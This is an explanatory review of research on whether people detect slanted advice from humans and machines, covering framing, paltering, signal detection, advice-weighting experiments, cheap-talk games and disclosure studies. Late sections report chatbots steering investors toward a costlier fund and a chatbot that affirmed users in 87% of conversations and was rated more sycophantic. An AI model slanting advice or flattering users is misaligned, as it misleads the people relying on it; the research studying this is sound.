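# Can people detect slant in advice from humans and machines?

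## What slant is and what counts as detecting it

Slant in advice is a systematic lean towards a conclusion, for reasons other than the evidence or the listener's interest. A broker who steers every client to the fund that pays the best commission gives slanted advice. So does a doctor who plays down a treatment out of loyalty to a rival school, or a chatbot that favours one political party whatever the user asks. The adviser, whether a person or a machine, may not know about the lean. Psychologists, economists and communication researchers have studied how often people notice slant, how often they see it where there is none, and whether noticing it helps them. Their answers depend a good deal on what they count as slant and as noticing it.

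### The forms it takes

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, trace the word "slanting" to Samuel Hayakawa, who used it in 1940 to mean selecting details that favour or disfavour the subject. In their invented example, a statistics office announces that unemployment has risen from 6.1 to 6.3 percent. One newspaper runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow", reports 200,000 more people out of work, quotes a gloomy Harvard economist and prints a photograph of a queue for benefits. Another runs "Turnaround in Sight", reports a rise of just 0.2 percent and quotes a cheerful strategist from an investment bank. Neither story contains a false statement, but the gloomy one omits the old rate and the cheerful one omits the new rate.

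The choice of expert there is selection, and leaving out the figures is omission. Framing is how a fact is worded and presented, and it can make the same number look like a sign of recession or of recovery. Ordering matters too, because a reader who stops early sees only what comes first. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) compares how three outlets opened their reports of a 2003 battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra. Fox News began with US forces killing at least 54 Iraqis while fighting off ambushes. The New York Times began with American commanders calling the deaths a lesson to insurgents, and with Iraqis disputing the toll. Al Jazeera began with the commanders admitting they had no proof, and with civilian corpses at the hospital.

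An adviser can also slant advice towards what the listener already thinks. The listener's view determines only the direction of the slant, and the adviser still has to create it by selecting, omitting, ordering or framing information.

### Error, lies and interests

In *Bias: A Philosophical Study*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm. He contrasts it with mere incompetence, which produces random errors, as when a tired accountant gets some sums too high and others too low. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that a basketball referee could misjudge one kind of collision in the same way every time, for both teams, and nobody would call the referee biased. The objection seems right, and it is a reason to include a cause in the definition of slant. An adviser who makes the same mistake in every interest calculation may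 overrate long-term bonds for years, but the adviser has no attraction to bonds as such, and correcting the formula would solve the problem. The distinction is thin, and a client would see no difference between this mistake and slant.

Lying and slant can each occur without the other. On the traditional definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar makes a statement to another person, believes it to be false, and intends the other person to believe it. Staying silent is therefore not lying, and neither is making a true statement that misleads. In the entry's example, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Some philosophers count any statement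 made to deceive as a lie. Even on their view, slant can occur without lying, because a slanted adviser may not intend to deceive anyone. Lying can also occur without slant, because slant is a systematic lean and a person may lie only once.

A conflict of interest exists when an adviser gains from one answer whether or not it is best for the listener. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for medicine, treats a conflict as a fact about the doctor's circumstances. It exists even if the money never sways the doctor, and finding one does not imply that the doctor has bad character. A conflict raises the risk of slant, so a patient who learns that a surgeon owns shares in the company that makes an implant knows that the surgeon's recommendation is more likely to be slanted, but not whether it is.

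### Four hard cases

Suppose a broker earns commission on one fund and recommends it to a client for whom it is the best choice. The advice was slanted if the broker would have recommended that fund even when another was better, although the slant did no harm this time. A broker who would have switched to the better fund has a conflict of interest but no slant. One recommendation isn't enough to tell which kind of broker gave it. That requires a series of recommendations, including some made when the commission and the client's interest favor different funds.

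Advisers can give slanted advice in good faith. Someone who grew up with one party's view of taxation may sincerely pass on a lopsided picture. This is slant if loyalty or habit made the picture lopsided, but not if the evidence did. As Kelly's reviewer points out, people who once concluded from what they could see that the sun circles the earth were wrong without being biased. An adviser who reasons well from sources chosen for comfort falls between these cases. It seems fairest to call that slant too, since the adviser chose the sources for a reason other than the evidence. Money can also influence advisers without their noticing, and the National Academies cite research suggesting that even small gifts may do so. Leaving intent out of the definition also lets us apply it to machines without deciding whether they have intentions.

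True statements chosen to mislead are the clearest case of slant without lying. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) calls this paltering and gives the example of a recruiter who has found only one suitable candidate, Claire. The recruiter tells her that more than 100 people applied and that the ten with the strongest credentials came for interviews. Both statements are true, but Claire will probably conclude that others are ready to take the job. This example comes from bargaining, but a financial adviser can mislead a client in the same way by mentioning only a fund's four good years.

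Advice can also slant toward what the listener already believes. Agreement alone doesn't show this slant, since the listener may be right. The advice is slanted if the adviser would have told someone of the opposite opinion the opposite thing. This is very hard to detect from a single conversation, and Gentzkow and Shapiro show that even a perfectly rational listener has grounds for mistaking such slant for quality. An inaccurate source contradicts the truth more often than an accurate one, so a listener who is fairly sure of something should take contradiction as a sign that the source is inaccurate.

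An example in the form of their model shows the size of the effect. A listener thinks it 75% likely that a tax cut will raise growth, and thinks the adviser is equally likely to be always right or right 80% of the time. If the adviser honestly reports that the tax cut will raise growth, the listener should raise the probability that the adviser is always right from 50% to 54%. If the adviser honestly reports that it won't, the listener should lower that probability from 50% to 42%. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore get slant towards readers' beliefs even when readers want only the truth, whereas Mullainathan and Shleifer get it by assuming that readers enjoy confirmation.

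### Suspecting, locating, correcting, reporting

People can succeed or fail at four separate things when they receive slanted advice, and studies do not always use "detection" to mean the same one. They can suspect that the advice is slanted. They can identify the direction of the slant, which a yes-or-no question about bias does not test, because two readers may both call a newspaper biased but name opposite sides. They can correct for the slant by adjusting their own judgment to remove its effect. And they can report it to someone else, such as a regulator or the company that runs a chatbot.

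To correct for slant, a listener has to know its size as well as its direction. Suppose a dealer adds £1,500 to an honest valuation of a car. A buyer who suspects this and knocks off £500 still overpays by £1,000, while one who knocks off £3,000 offers £1,500 too little and may lose a fair deal. Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010) quotes a 1994 passage in which the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke reviewed studies that had warned people about potentially biasing information. The results varied. In some studies awareness removed the unwanted influence altogether, and in others people adjusted too little.

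The four are also not steps that people must take in order. Someone who habitually halves every salesman's claims may correct for slant quite well without suspecting a particular salesman. People may also suspect slant but not report it, because reporting it is an accusation. The National Academies note that doctors sometimes take offence at the mere mention of a conflict of interest because they hear an attack on their integrity.

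### Hits, false alarms and d′

Even for plain suspicion, counting how often people catch slanted advice is not enough, because a listener who calls everything slanted will catch all of it. Psychologists deal with this through signal detection theory, which uses two rates. The hit rate (H) is the share of slanted advice that people call slanted, and the false-alarm rate (F) is the share of unslanted advice that they call slanted.

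The theory pictures each piece of advice as leaving the listener with some impression of slant, weak or strong. Impressions of fair advice spread out in a bell curve. Impressions of slanted advice form a curve of the same width, further up the scale if the listener has any ability to tell the two apart. The listener sets a threshold somewhere and calls everything above it slanted. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

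d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.54) is 0.10 and z(0.10) is −1.28. Moving the threshold changes H and F together but does not change d′, so a suspicious listener and a trusting one can have the same d′.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 54% of people who had used a politically slanted chatbot said it was biased when asked. How well they detected the slant also depends on the false-alarm rate, which is the share of people who would call a fair chatbot biased. Sensitivity, d′, is the z-score of the hit rate (here 54%) minus the z-score of the false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate were 50%, d′ would be 0.10 − 0 = 0.10, and people could barely tell a slanted chatbot from a fair one. If it were 10%, d′ would be 0.10 + 1.28 = 1.38, and they could tell them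 apart fairly well.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | d′ at a 54% hit rate | Share of "slanted" verdicts that are right, if half of all advice is slanted | The same, if a tenth is slanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.42 | 44% | 8% |
| 50% | 0.10 | 52% | 11% |
| 30% | 0.62 | 64% | 17% |
| 10% | 1.38 | 84% | 38% |

So a hit rate alone does not measure detection. The right-hand column shows another problem for anyone who collects complaints. Where slant is rare, most accusations are wrong even when the people making them are good at spotting slant, because most of the advice they judge is fair and they mistake some of it for slanted.

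### Lie detection as a benchmark

More research exists on detecting lies than on detecting slant, so the research on lies is a useful yardstick. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. The judges did not know the speakers and had no training, polygraph or other aid. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 messages of under a minute. Judges overall were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and no sample did better than 73%.

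The 54% is the share of correct verdicts on lies and truths together, and is unrelated to the chatbot figure. The hit rate for lies was 47.55%, and since people recognised 61.34% of truths, the false-alarm rate was about 39%. Bond and DePaulo put the mean d′ at 0.24. They also found that in studies where people caught more lies, people tended to wrongly doubt more truths. They concluded that results differed mainly in the judges' threshold for calling a statement a lie and much less in their skill, so a high hit rate in one of these experiments mostly indicates that the judges were suspicious.

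Bond and DePaulo argue that the skill is not negligible. Measured against how much judges differ from one another, the effect is larger than most effects in social psychology. For someone deciding whether to trust a particular statement, though, the relevant figure is the 54% accuracy rate, which is poor.

Levine stresses in *Deception Detection Accuracy* that most people believe messages more often than they doubt them. Accuracy therefore depends on the mix of true and false messages. At Bond and DePaulo's rates, a judge would be right 60% of the time if nine messages in ten were true and 49% if nine in ten were lies, with no change in ability.

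In *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) compare two explanations for why people are so bad at detecting lies. People may rely on the wrong cues, or there may be few good ones. The first explanation has some support, since Levine (2018) reports that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact. But good cues are scarce. Of 158 kinds of behaviour that researchers have examined, most have no link to lying and the rest have a weak one. What skill people have seems to come largely from words. In Bond and DePaulo's data, judges who saw video without sound were right 50.5% of the time, against 54% for those who could also hear the speaker. Judges who read a transcript also did better than those who watched silent video.

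Slant made of true statements gives a listener even fewer cues than a lie does. There is no false sentence to check against the record. A sincere adviser has nothing to hide and so nothing to let slip, and a palterer can take comfort in having told the truth. The adviser has left out the facts that would reveal the slant, and a listener who does not already know them cannot notice that they are missing. Rogers and colleagues expected paltering to be very difficult to detect largely for this reason, though this was a premise of their hypotheses, not a measurement of d′. But people taking advice can often get a second opinion, while judges in lie-detection studies had only the speaker to go on. A listener who knows the subject may also spot a missing year in a fund's record at once, though most people ask for advice because they do not know the subject.

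### Advice as a credence good

Economists use the term "credence goods" for things whose quality the buyer cannot judge even afterwards. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) calls clothes a search good, because a shopper can inspect them before paying, and wine an experience good, because a drinker finds out about it by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which normal use does not reveal. Their example is the removal of an appendix, which is worth having only if the organ is diseased. The patient cannot tell whether it was, because he feels fine afterwards either way.

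Much advice is hard to check. The client of a cautious financial adviser never sees the returns on the portfolio the adviser discouraged. Sometimes the recipient can check, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) note in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* with the example of a car owner who can inspect the part the mechanic replaced. But the National Academies observe that many medical decisions are close calls with plausible reasons on each side, and that even people competent to judge a decision may be able to do so only after the damage is done.

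Listeners therefore rarely learn whether they judged slant correctly. An experimenter who wrote the advice knows which of it was slanted and can count hits and false alarms. A patient who distrusted a sound recommendation may never find out that it was sound, and so has no reason to become less suspicious and no chance to get better at detecting slant. Advisers also face less pressure to be accurate when their advice is hard to check. Gentzkow and Shapiro predict the least slant where the truth comes out quickly. They point to local sports columnists, who do not unduly favour the home team when they forecast results that every reader will know by the end of the game. They expect more slant in reporting on a distant war or the effects of a tax, where the result comes late or never.

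## How people weigh advice, and how slant gets through

People who cannot tell whether advice is slanted can still limit the harm by shifting their opinions only slightly towards it. Most people do this, and psychologists have measured the size of the shift since the 1990s. Holding back reduces the effect of slant but rarely removes it, and it also makes people benefit less from honest advice.

### The judge-adviser experiment

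In the standard experiment, a participant called the judge estimates a quantity, such as the distance between two cities or the year of a historical event. The judge then sees the estimate of an adviser, who may be another participant, an expert or a computer program. Finally the judge gives a second estimate, which may be the same as the first. Experimenters often pay judges for accuracy, which gives them a reason to use good advice. The result is a number called the weight of advice:

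weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A judge who ignores the advice gives it a weight of 0, one who adopts it gives it a weight of 1, and one who moves halfway toward it gives it a weight of 0.5.

Suppose a collector thinks a print is worth £100, and a dealer who wants to sell it says £140. The dealer privately agrees with the collector, so £40 of the dealer's figure is slant. If the collector gives the advice a weight of 0.3, the final estimate is 100 + 0.3 × (140 − 100) = £112. The slant that reaches the final estimate is the weight times the slant in the advice, here 0.3 × 40 = £12. A more suspicious collector with a weight of 0.1 would end at £104, and only a weight of 0 removes the slant completely. A collector who knew that this dealer adds £40 would subtract it first, see that the dealer's real opinion was £100, and keep the estimate at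 £100.

General distrust would make the collector discount honest dealers' valuations too. The table compares the dealer above with an honest one who says £140 about a print that is worth £140.

| How the collector treats the £140 | Error if £40 of it is slant | Error if it is honest and right |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.5 | £20 | £20 |
| Weight 0.3 | £12 | £28 |
| Weight 0.1 | £4 | £36 |
| Weight 0 | £0 | £40 |
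| Knows the slant, subtracts it, then weight 0.5 | £0 | £20 |

Giving advice less weight reduces one of the errors in the table but increases the other. Of the options in the table, only knowing the slant reduces one without increasing the other.

### How much weight people give

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called the habit of favouring one's own opinion egocentric discounting. When they asked students to date historical events, the students gave advice an average weight of 0.29. Across 53 articles and 17,296 participants, the average is higher, at 0.39. That figure is probably a little too high, because studies with low weights appear to have gone unpublished and experimenters usually record a 0 instead of a negative weight when a participant moves away from the advice. It also includes at least 16 data sets (of 129) from papers co-authored by Francesca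 Gino, whom Harvard found to have committed research misconduct in other work. Excluding them would lower the average by roughly 0.01. The weight did not vary with participants' sex, their country's individualism or, among adults under 65, their age.

Psychologists usually treat 0.5 as the right weight for an adviser who is as good as the person being advised, because averaging two independent estimates cancels some of the error in each. According to *Seeking advice*, the most consistent finding in this research is that people give advice too little weight. A common explanation is that people know their own reasons but can't see the adviser's.

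But is it really a mistake? The thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* accepts that participants would earn more in these experiments if they took more advice, and argues that they bring in a caution that serves them well outside the laboratory, where trusting too much can end very badly. A little algebra shows how much caution slant would justify. Suppose the judge and the adviser make independent errors of the same typical size σ, and the adviser also adds a slant b that the judge can't identify. The weight that gives the smallest expected squared error is

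w = σ² / (2σ² + b²)

The best weight to give advice is 0.5 when there is no slant and one third when the slant is as large as a typical error. The observed weight of 0.39 is right for a slant of about three quarters of a typical error. That seems a reasonable amount to expect from a salesman, but too much to expect from the advisers in most of these experiments, who have nothing to gain by misleading anyone. Discounting advice is therefore reasonable as a general policy but wrong for many particular advisers. Even a listener who uses the best weight lets through a third of the slant when it is as large as a typical error.

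Averages also hide differences between people. A weight of 0.3 could mean that every collector moves 30% of the way to the dealer's figure, or that three in ten adopt it and the other seven ignore it. The average error from £40 of slant is £12 in both cases, but in the second, three of the ten collectors take on the full £40. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues separated these responses in over 100,000 judgments from 49 studies in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*. Compromise was the most common response, and full adoption was fairly rare. But the studies differed a lot, and in some, judges declined advice more often than they compromised.

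How far people follow advice also depends on the kind of question. When judges know nothing special about the adviser, they move about 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with one definite answer, and about 55% on matters of opinion or forecasts. A slant of £40 would therefore shift their answer by about £14 in the first case and £22 in the second. People thus rely on advisers more where the advice is harder to check. Perhaps they feel less sure of their own view there, or see agreement with others as part of what makes an opinion correct.

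### Good, poor and useless advisers

People respond to what they hear about an adviser's quality. They give advice a weight of about 0.48 when the experimenter describes the adviser as good, 0.37 when the description is neutral and 0.32 when the adviser is described as poor. The difference between neutral and poor is small. In the collector's case, hearing that the dealer was a poor judge of prints would reduce the slant that gets through from about £15 to £13. One explanation for the small difference is that people are already almost as cautious with an unknown adviser as with a bad one, because they worry more about bad advice than they hope for good.

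These weights reflect how the adviser was described, which may not match how accurate the adviser really is. Researchers could establish the accuracy of the advice for only 35% of the results, so the pooled data are a weak test of whether judges can detect the quality of advice without being told. Slanted advice harms the listener most when the adviser has a good reputation, because the listener will then take on nearly half the slant.

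In four experiments reported in *On the Inability to Ignore Useless Advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017), judges shifted their estimates towards advice that they considered useless. The shift remained after the researchers accounted for how much the judges meant to use the advice. The researchers attribute it to anchoring, the tendency of a number that someone has just seen to pull their later estimates towards it. If that is right, a collector may decide that the dealer's figure of £140 is worthless and still end up a few pounds above £100.

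### What the adviser leaves out

An adviser can also slant advice by leaving things out, rather than by adding an amount to a number that a well-informed listener could subtract. Suppose a fund returned 2, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 14 percent over six years, and a salesman mentions only the best three. A client who averages those three expects 12%, but the true average is 8%. A client who remembers that there were six years can do much better without learning anything more, by reasoning that the missing years were probably worse. If this client supposes that those years returned between 0 and 10 percent, or 5% on average, the estimate is 8.5%.

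In *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), the economist Benjamin Enke tested whether people reason like the second client. Participants estimated the average of a set of numbers after seeing only a selection that favoured their own first guess. They knew how the selection worked, so they could roughly infer the missing numbers. A substantial share simply averaged the numbers they saw. Enke's further experiments suggest that many participants did not think of the missing numbers at all, and that this happened less often when the calculation was easier. These participants could probably have made the adjustment if they had thought of it.

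In Enke's study, a mechanical rule determined which numbers were missing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied people who choose what to withhold. A sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and can either show it to a receiver or stay silent, but cannot lie. The receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more for accurate guesses, and senders earn more when the guess is high.

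In theory, receivers should be able to work out what a silent sender has. A sender with a 5 will show it. Receivers then know that a silent sender has 4 or less, so a sender with a 4 gains by showing it too. The same reasoning applies to 3 and then to 2. Only senders with a 1 have no reason to show their number, so receivers should treat silence as a 1. In the experiments, senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers guessed too high when a sender stayed silent. The senders expected this, and their beliefs about the receivers were accurate on average. So people can understand why they themselves might withhold a number and still guess too high when someone else does.

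The right inference is harder to draw outside the laboratory. Receivers in this game knew that the sender had a number and had chosen not to show it, but a patient whose doctor doesn't mention a side effect can't tell whether the doctor is hiding it, has forgotten it or never knew of it. The patient can ask directly about side effects, and the doctor can then no longer stay innocently silent, but the experiments suggest that the hard part is thinking to ask.

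### Learning slant from results

Jin, Luca and Martin found that receivers were not sceptical enough when they did not get repeated feedback, so experience can help. Someone who knows how often an adviser's past estimates were too high can subtract the difference, as the well-informed collector did.

Ordinary errors scatter in both directions and slant does not, so the average of many errors shows the slant. After n results, the average still varies by chance with a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is again the typical size of an ordinary error. If we ask for a slant at least twice as large as this before believing in it, the listener needs about

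n = (2σ / b)²

results. A slant as large as a typical error takes 4 results to detect, one half as large takes 16, and one a quarter as large takes 64. A person who orders dinner through the same app twice a week could discover within two months that its delivery times are too optimistic by half a typical error. Someone who buys three houses in a lifetime will never learn this about a surveyor.

The results also have to be prompt and clear. A listener can check a delivery time the same evening, but pension advice may take thirty years to prove good or bad, and by then unforeseen market changes will also have affected the result. A bad year does not show that the advice was slanted, because investments chosen on good advice also have bad years.

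Even a listener who has seen many results can miss slant, for two further reasons. First, an adviser may slant only the recommendations that pay a commission. If one in four does, the average slant across all recommendations is a quarter of what it would be if every one were slanted, and detecting it takes about sixteen times as many results unless the listener knows which recommendations to examine separately. Second, the listener may see the results of only some kinds of advice. For example, a client might buy a share that a broker praised and see it fall, but never buy a share that the broker criticized or follow its price. The client may then learn that the broker praises too much without being able to learn that the broker also criticizes too much.

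In *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung propose that when people can't find out whether advice was right, they may judge the adviser by how often the advice agrees with their own opinions, giving agreement more weight when they were confident. This works well enough for people who are usually right, but it can't expose a slant they share with the adviser.

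### Human and machine advisers

If people distrusted machines more than humans, less slant would get through from a chatbot. Research on whether they do was split for years. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015, after finding that people who had seen a forecasting algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm had done better. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found instead that participants gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. Their judge-adviser experiments covered judgments about people's weights, song rankings and romantic attraction. They also point to experiments from the 1990s in which people agreed more with an argument about a logic problem when it supposedly came from an "expert system", even after seeing the system err. Darrah, Cheung and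 colleagues reported appreciation again in 2026, in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*.

People sometimes resist advice from machines and sometimes prefer it, depending largely on the task. *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* (2025), a press release in National Law Review, describes a meta-analysis in which people often preferred a human to diagnose skin cancer but readily turned to AI to forecast share prices. According to the release, people favour a machine when they think it is more capable than a human and don't need advice tailored to them. The studies also measure different things, and people's stated preference for human advisers may have little to do with how much they change their own estimates when a machine gives them a number.

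In three experiments with more than 1,250 people, the psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes measured whether people preferred advice from a human or an AI, and how much each influenced them. The study appeared in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, and Antipov (2026) describes it for a Russian news site in *Ненавидите нейросети?*. Most participants first said they would rather have financial advice from a human. They then studied some investments, decided provisionally how much to put in, received advice from a human or an AI at random, and could change the amount. Real money depended on the outcome. In all three experiments, participants moved about as far towards the AI's advice as towards the human's. In the one experiment that also measured trust, people who trusted AI less were more likely to ask for a human, but they were no less influenced when they got the AI.

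Musso and Kappes suggest that people may dislike AI for reasons that hardly affect how they judge a particular recommendation. That seems plausible, since someone who objects to AI because it threatens jobs has no reason to think its advice about a bond fund is wrong. The result suggests that a general suspicion of AI may do little to protect people against slant. This evidence is indirect, though, because Musso and Kappes did not examine how good the advice was, and suspicion might matter more when advice looks odd. The format also gave participants some practice. An earlier poster, *What is the role of preferences in learning from advice* (Musso and Kappes, 2023), describes two experiments of this kind that ran for 32 and 26 rounds.

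Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested slanted advice in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was cheaper overall however much they invested (University of Bayreuth, 2026). A chatbot that promoted the cheaper fund raised the share of correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the more expensive fund cut it by almost 30. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less than the chatbots did. Participants could have checked the advice by calculating which fund was cheaper, a defence that most people taking financial advice lack.

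Humans and machines had about equal influence in Musso and Kappes's investment experiments, while the machine had more influence in Bayreuth. This may be partly due to differences in how much the advisers say. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a donation experiment from November 2026 in which a chatbot wrote an average of 525 words per conversation and human advisers wrote 64.5. The chatbot also gave more facts and explained its recommendations more often.

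Each decision-maker in that experiment had a chance of winning £97 and chose how much of it to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Those who talked to the chatbot rated their adviser as 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than those who talked to a person did, and 0.63 standard deviations more sycophantic. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed their adviser was human, but the main results were the same among those who did.

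The results don't show that people noticed the chatbot's slant and resisted it. When advisers named an amount, the chatbot suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90, so the two groups of listeners were under nearly the same pressure. The comparison with people who got no advice is also uncertain. They donated £4.60 more than the chatbot group, and Maier and colleagues' analysis gives only weak evidence that the true difference is zero.

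It is also hard to treat the sycophancy rating as evidence that participants detected slant. The rating combined four statements about whether the adviser had agreed with the participant's initial view and reassured them about it. The chat logs support the ratings, since the chatbot affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of its conversations, and human advisers did so in 47% of theirs. But participants who saw more of this agreement rated their adviser, whether person or machine, as less manipulative, so they apparently took the agreement as a good sign.

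The study does not establish whether the chatbot slanted its advice towards its listeners. When the researchers asked the same model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, so its much lower suggestions in conversation were partly a response to the people it was talking to. Maier and colleagues think it accommodated those people's perspectives. Some of that could be good advice, since a person who is short of money has a reason to keep more. The researchers did not test whether the chatbot would have suggested a different amount if the same person had started with a different opinion.

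## Do people discount advisers whose interests or leanings they know?

People often know which answer an adviser wants to give. A dealer wants to sell the car, and a newspaper that has backed the same party for forty years will probably back it again. They can then discount the advice that serves the adviser's interest and still believe the rest. Newspaper readers and professional investors seem to do this fairly well. Small investors do it badly, and in a 2026 experiment people followed a bank's chatbot as readily as they followed a chatbot with no declared interest.

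### What a well-informed listener would do

Suppose a bank's own fund is the best choice for half of its customers. The bank's adviser earns a bonus on the fund, and recommends it to every customer for whom it is best and to 60% of the others. Out of 100 customers, the adviser therefore recommends the fund to the 50 for whom it is best and to 30 of the other 50. A customer who hears the recommendation should raise the probability that the fund is best from 50% to 62.5%, or 50 in 80. A customer whom the adviser steers away from the fund should lower the probability to zero, because the adviser always recommends the fund when it is best. Advice against the adviser's interest should therefore change the customer's estimate by 50 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for advice in line with it.

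The shift is four times as large for the 20 customers as for the 80, so the rises and falls cancel out. If all customers reason this way, the bonus cannot improve their average opinion of the fund. It still does harm, because 30 in every 100 customers get a recommendation that is wrong for them and cannot tell that it is.

### When the adviser can say anything

This adviser had fixed habits, but a real one can change tactics once customers start to discount the advice. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out what happens when adviser and listener each anticipate the other. Economists call this cheap talk, because no message carries a penalty and the listener cannot verify what is said. Senders in Jin, Luca and Martin's game could stay silent but not lie, whereas in cheap talk they can say anything. Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender ends up being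 vague, revealing the range that contains the truth but not where in that range it falls.

In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) turned the theory into a small game. The sender sees a secret number, which is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 with equal probability, and sends a message about it. The receiver then chooses a whole number from 1 to 9. The receiver earns most by matching the secret number, but the sender earns most if the receiver overshoots it by a certain amount.

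Suppose that amount is 1.2 and receivers believe whatever they hear. A sender who sees a 3 wants the receiver to choose 4.2, and gets closer to that by reporting 5 than by reporting 3. Receivers who realise this can't take a report of 5 literally. The sender can still credibly say whether the number is low (1 or 3) or high (5, 7 or 9). Receivers then choose the average of the group, which is 2 for "low" and 7 for "high". The sender can no longer exaggerate slightly, and one who sees a 3 prefers to tell the truth because 2 is closer to 4.2 than 7 is.

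As the interests diverge further, less and less can get through. The table gives the most informative outcome that the theory allows.

| Overshoot the sender wants | What the sender can credibly convey | What the receiver chooses | Receiver's average points | Sender's average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The exact number | That number | 110 | 106 |
| 1.2 | "1 or 3" or "5, 7 or 9" | 2 or 7 | 95 | 90 |
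| 2 | "1" or "3, 5, 7 or 9" | 1 or 6 | 87 | 72 |
| 4 | Nothing | 5 | 72 | 29 |

When people played the game, senders conveyed less as the interests diverged, and receivers relied on them less, as predicted. Average earnings were also close to the predictions. But receivers trusted the messages more than the theory predicts, and still gave them some weight when the overshoot was 4, where they should have ignored every message.

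Receivers were partly right to listen, because senders were also more honest than the theory predicts. When senders in that version reported a 5, the secret number was 1 in 44% of cases, 5 in 29% and higher than 5 in only 11%, with an average of 3.25. A receiver's best choice was 3, which meant treating the message as informative but too high. Someone who believed the message would have chosen 5, and so would someone who ignored it, since 5 is the middle of the scale.

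Cai and Wang could sort about 75% of their participants into consistent types. Some receivers believed everything, while the more sophisticated types allowed for the sender's motive. The researchers found no clear sign that players learned over a 31-round session.

### Newspapers, drug trials and share ratings

Newspaper endorsements before an election are a good test outside the laboratory, because many readers know their paper's politics. *Media Bias and Influence* (Knight and Chiang, 2008) used daily surveys from the 2000 and 2004 American presidential campaigns to compare how a newspaper's readers intended to vote before and after it published its endorsement. Of the 32,014 people in the sample, 12% answered after the endorsement.

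The researchers estimated each newspaper's leaning from its owner and its readers' politics. They put the chance that the New York Times would endorse the Democrat in 2000 at 90%, compared with 54% for the Washington Post and 17% for the Dallas Morning News. By the same arithmetic as in the bank example, a New York Times endorsement of the Republican should have moved readers nine times as far as an endorsement of the Democrat.

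Readers seem to discount endorsements that they could predict from a newspaper's leaning. Knight and Chiang's estimates imply that the New York Times's endorsement of Gore and the Dallas Morning News's endorsement of Bush each won over less than 1% of readers. The Denver Post's surprising endorsement of Gore and the Chicago Sun-Times's surprising endorsement of Bush each won over about 3%. These figures come from one model fitted to all the newspapers together, not from counts of converts at each paper. Knight and Chiang also checked whether endorsements had any effect beyond what their credibility would justify, and found none. If that is right, a newspaper's known leaning gives its party no systematic advantage through endorsements.

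A partisan paper may also have few readers left to convert, which would produce the same pattern without any discounting. But the effect was stronger when the researchers looked only at moderate voters, which counts against that explanation. However, the result weakened when they allowed each newspaper's readers to follow their own trend, and it lost statistical significance when they measured a paper's leaning by the politics of its city instead of its readers. There is decent evidence that readers discount a paper's slant, but weaker evidence that they remove it completely.

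Doctors who read about drug trials can often see who paid for them. In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) gave physicians summaries of trials of three invented drugs. They randomly varied each trial's rigour and funding disclosure. The physicians recognised the more rigorous trials and trusted them more. They trusted trials less when a drug company had paid for them. According to NEJM Clinician, they placed the most trust in trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

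However, Kesselheim explained in Medical Xpress (2012) that physicians discounted company-funded trials by similar amounts whether the methods were good or poor. A large, blinded trial leaves a company less room to slant the result, so it seems to deserve a smaller discount. It may still deserve some discount, because a company can publish its favourable trials and withhold the others, however well it ran them.

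It's also uncertain how far doctors discount industry-funded research in ordinary reading. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) notes that the 269 participants knew the study was about funding, which gave them a reason to look for the disclosure and to act sceptical. In a randomised study of Dutch psychiatrists, *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, naming a company as the funder made no detectable difference to how reliable or relevant they found a trial. The researchers note that this fits poorly with psychiatrists' stated attitudes to the industry. A trial with general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, found no evidence that these disclosures had a large effect on their confidence.

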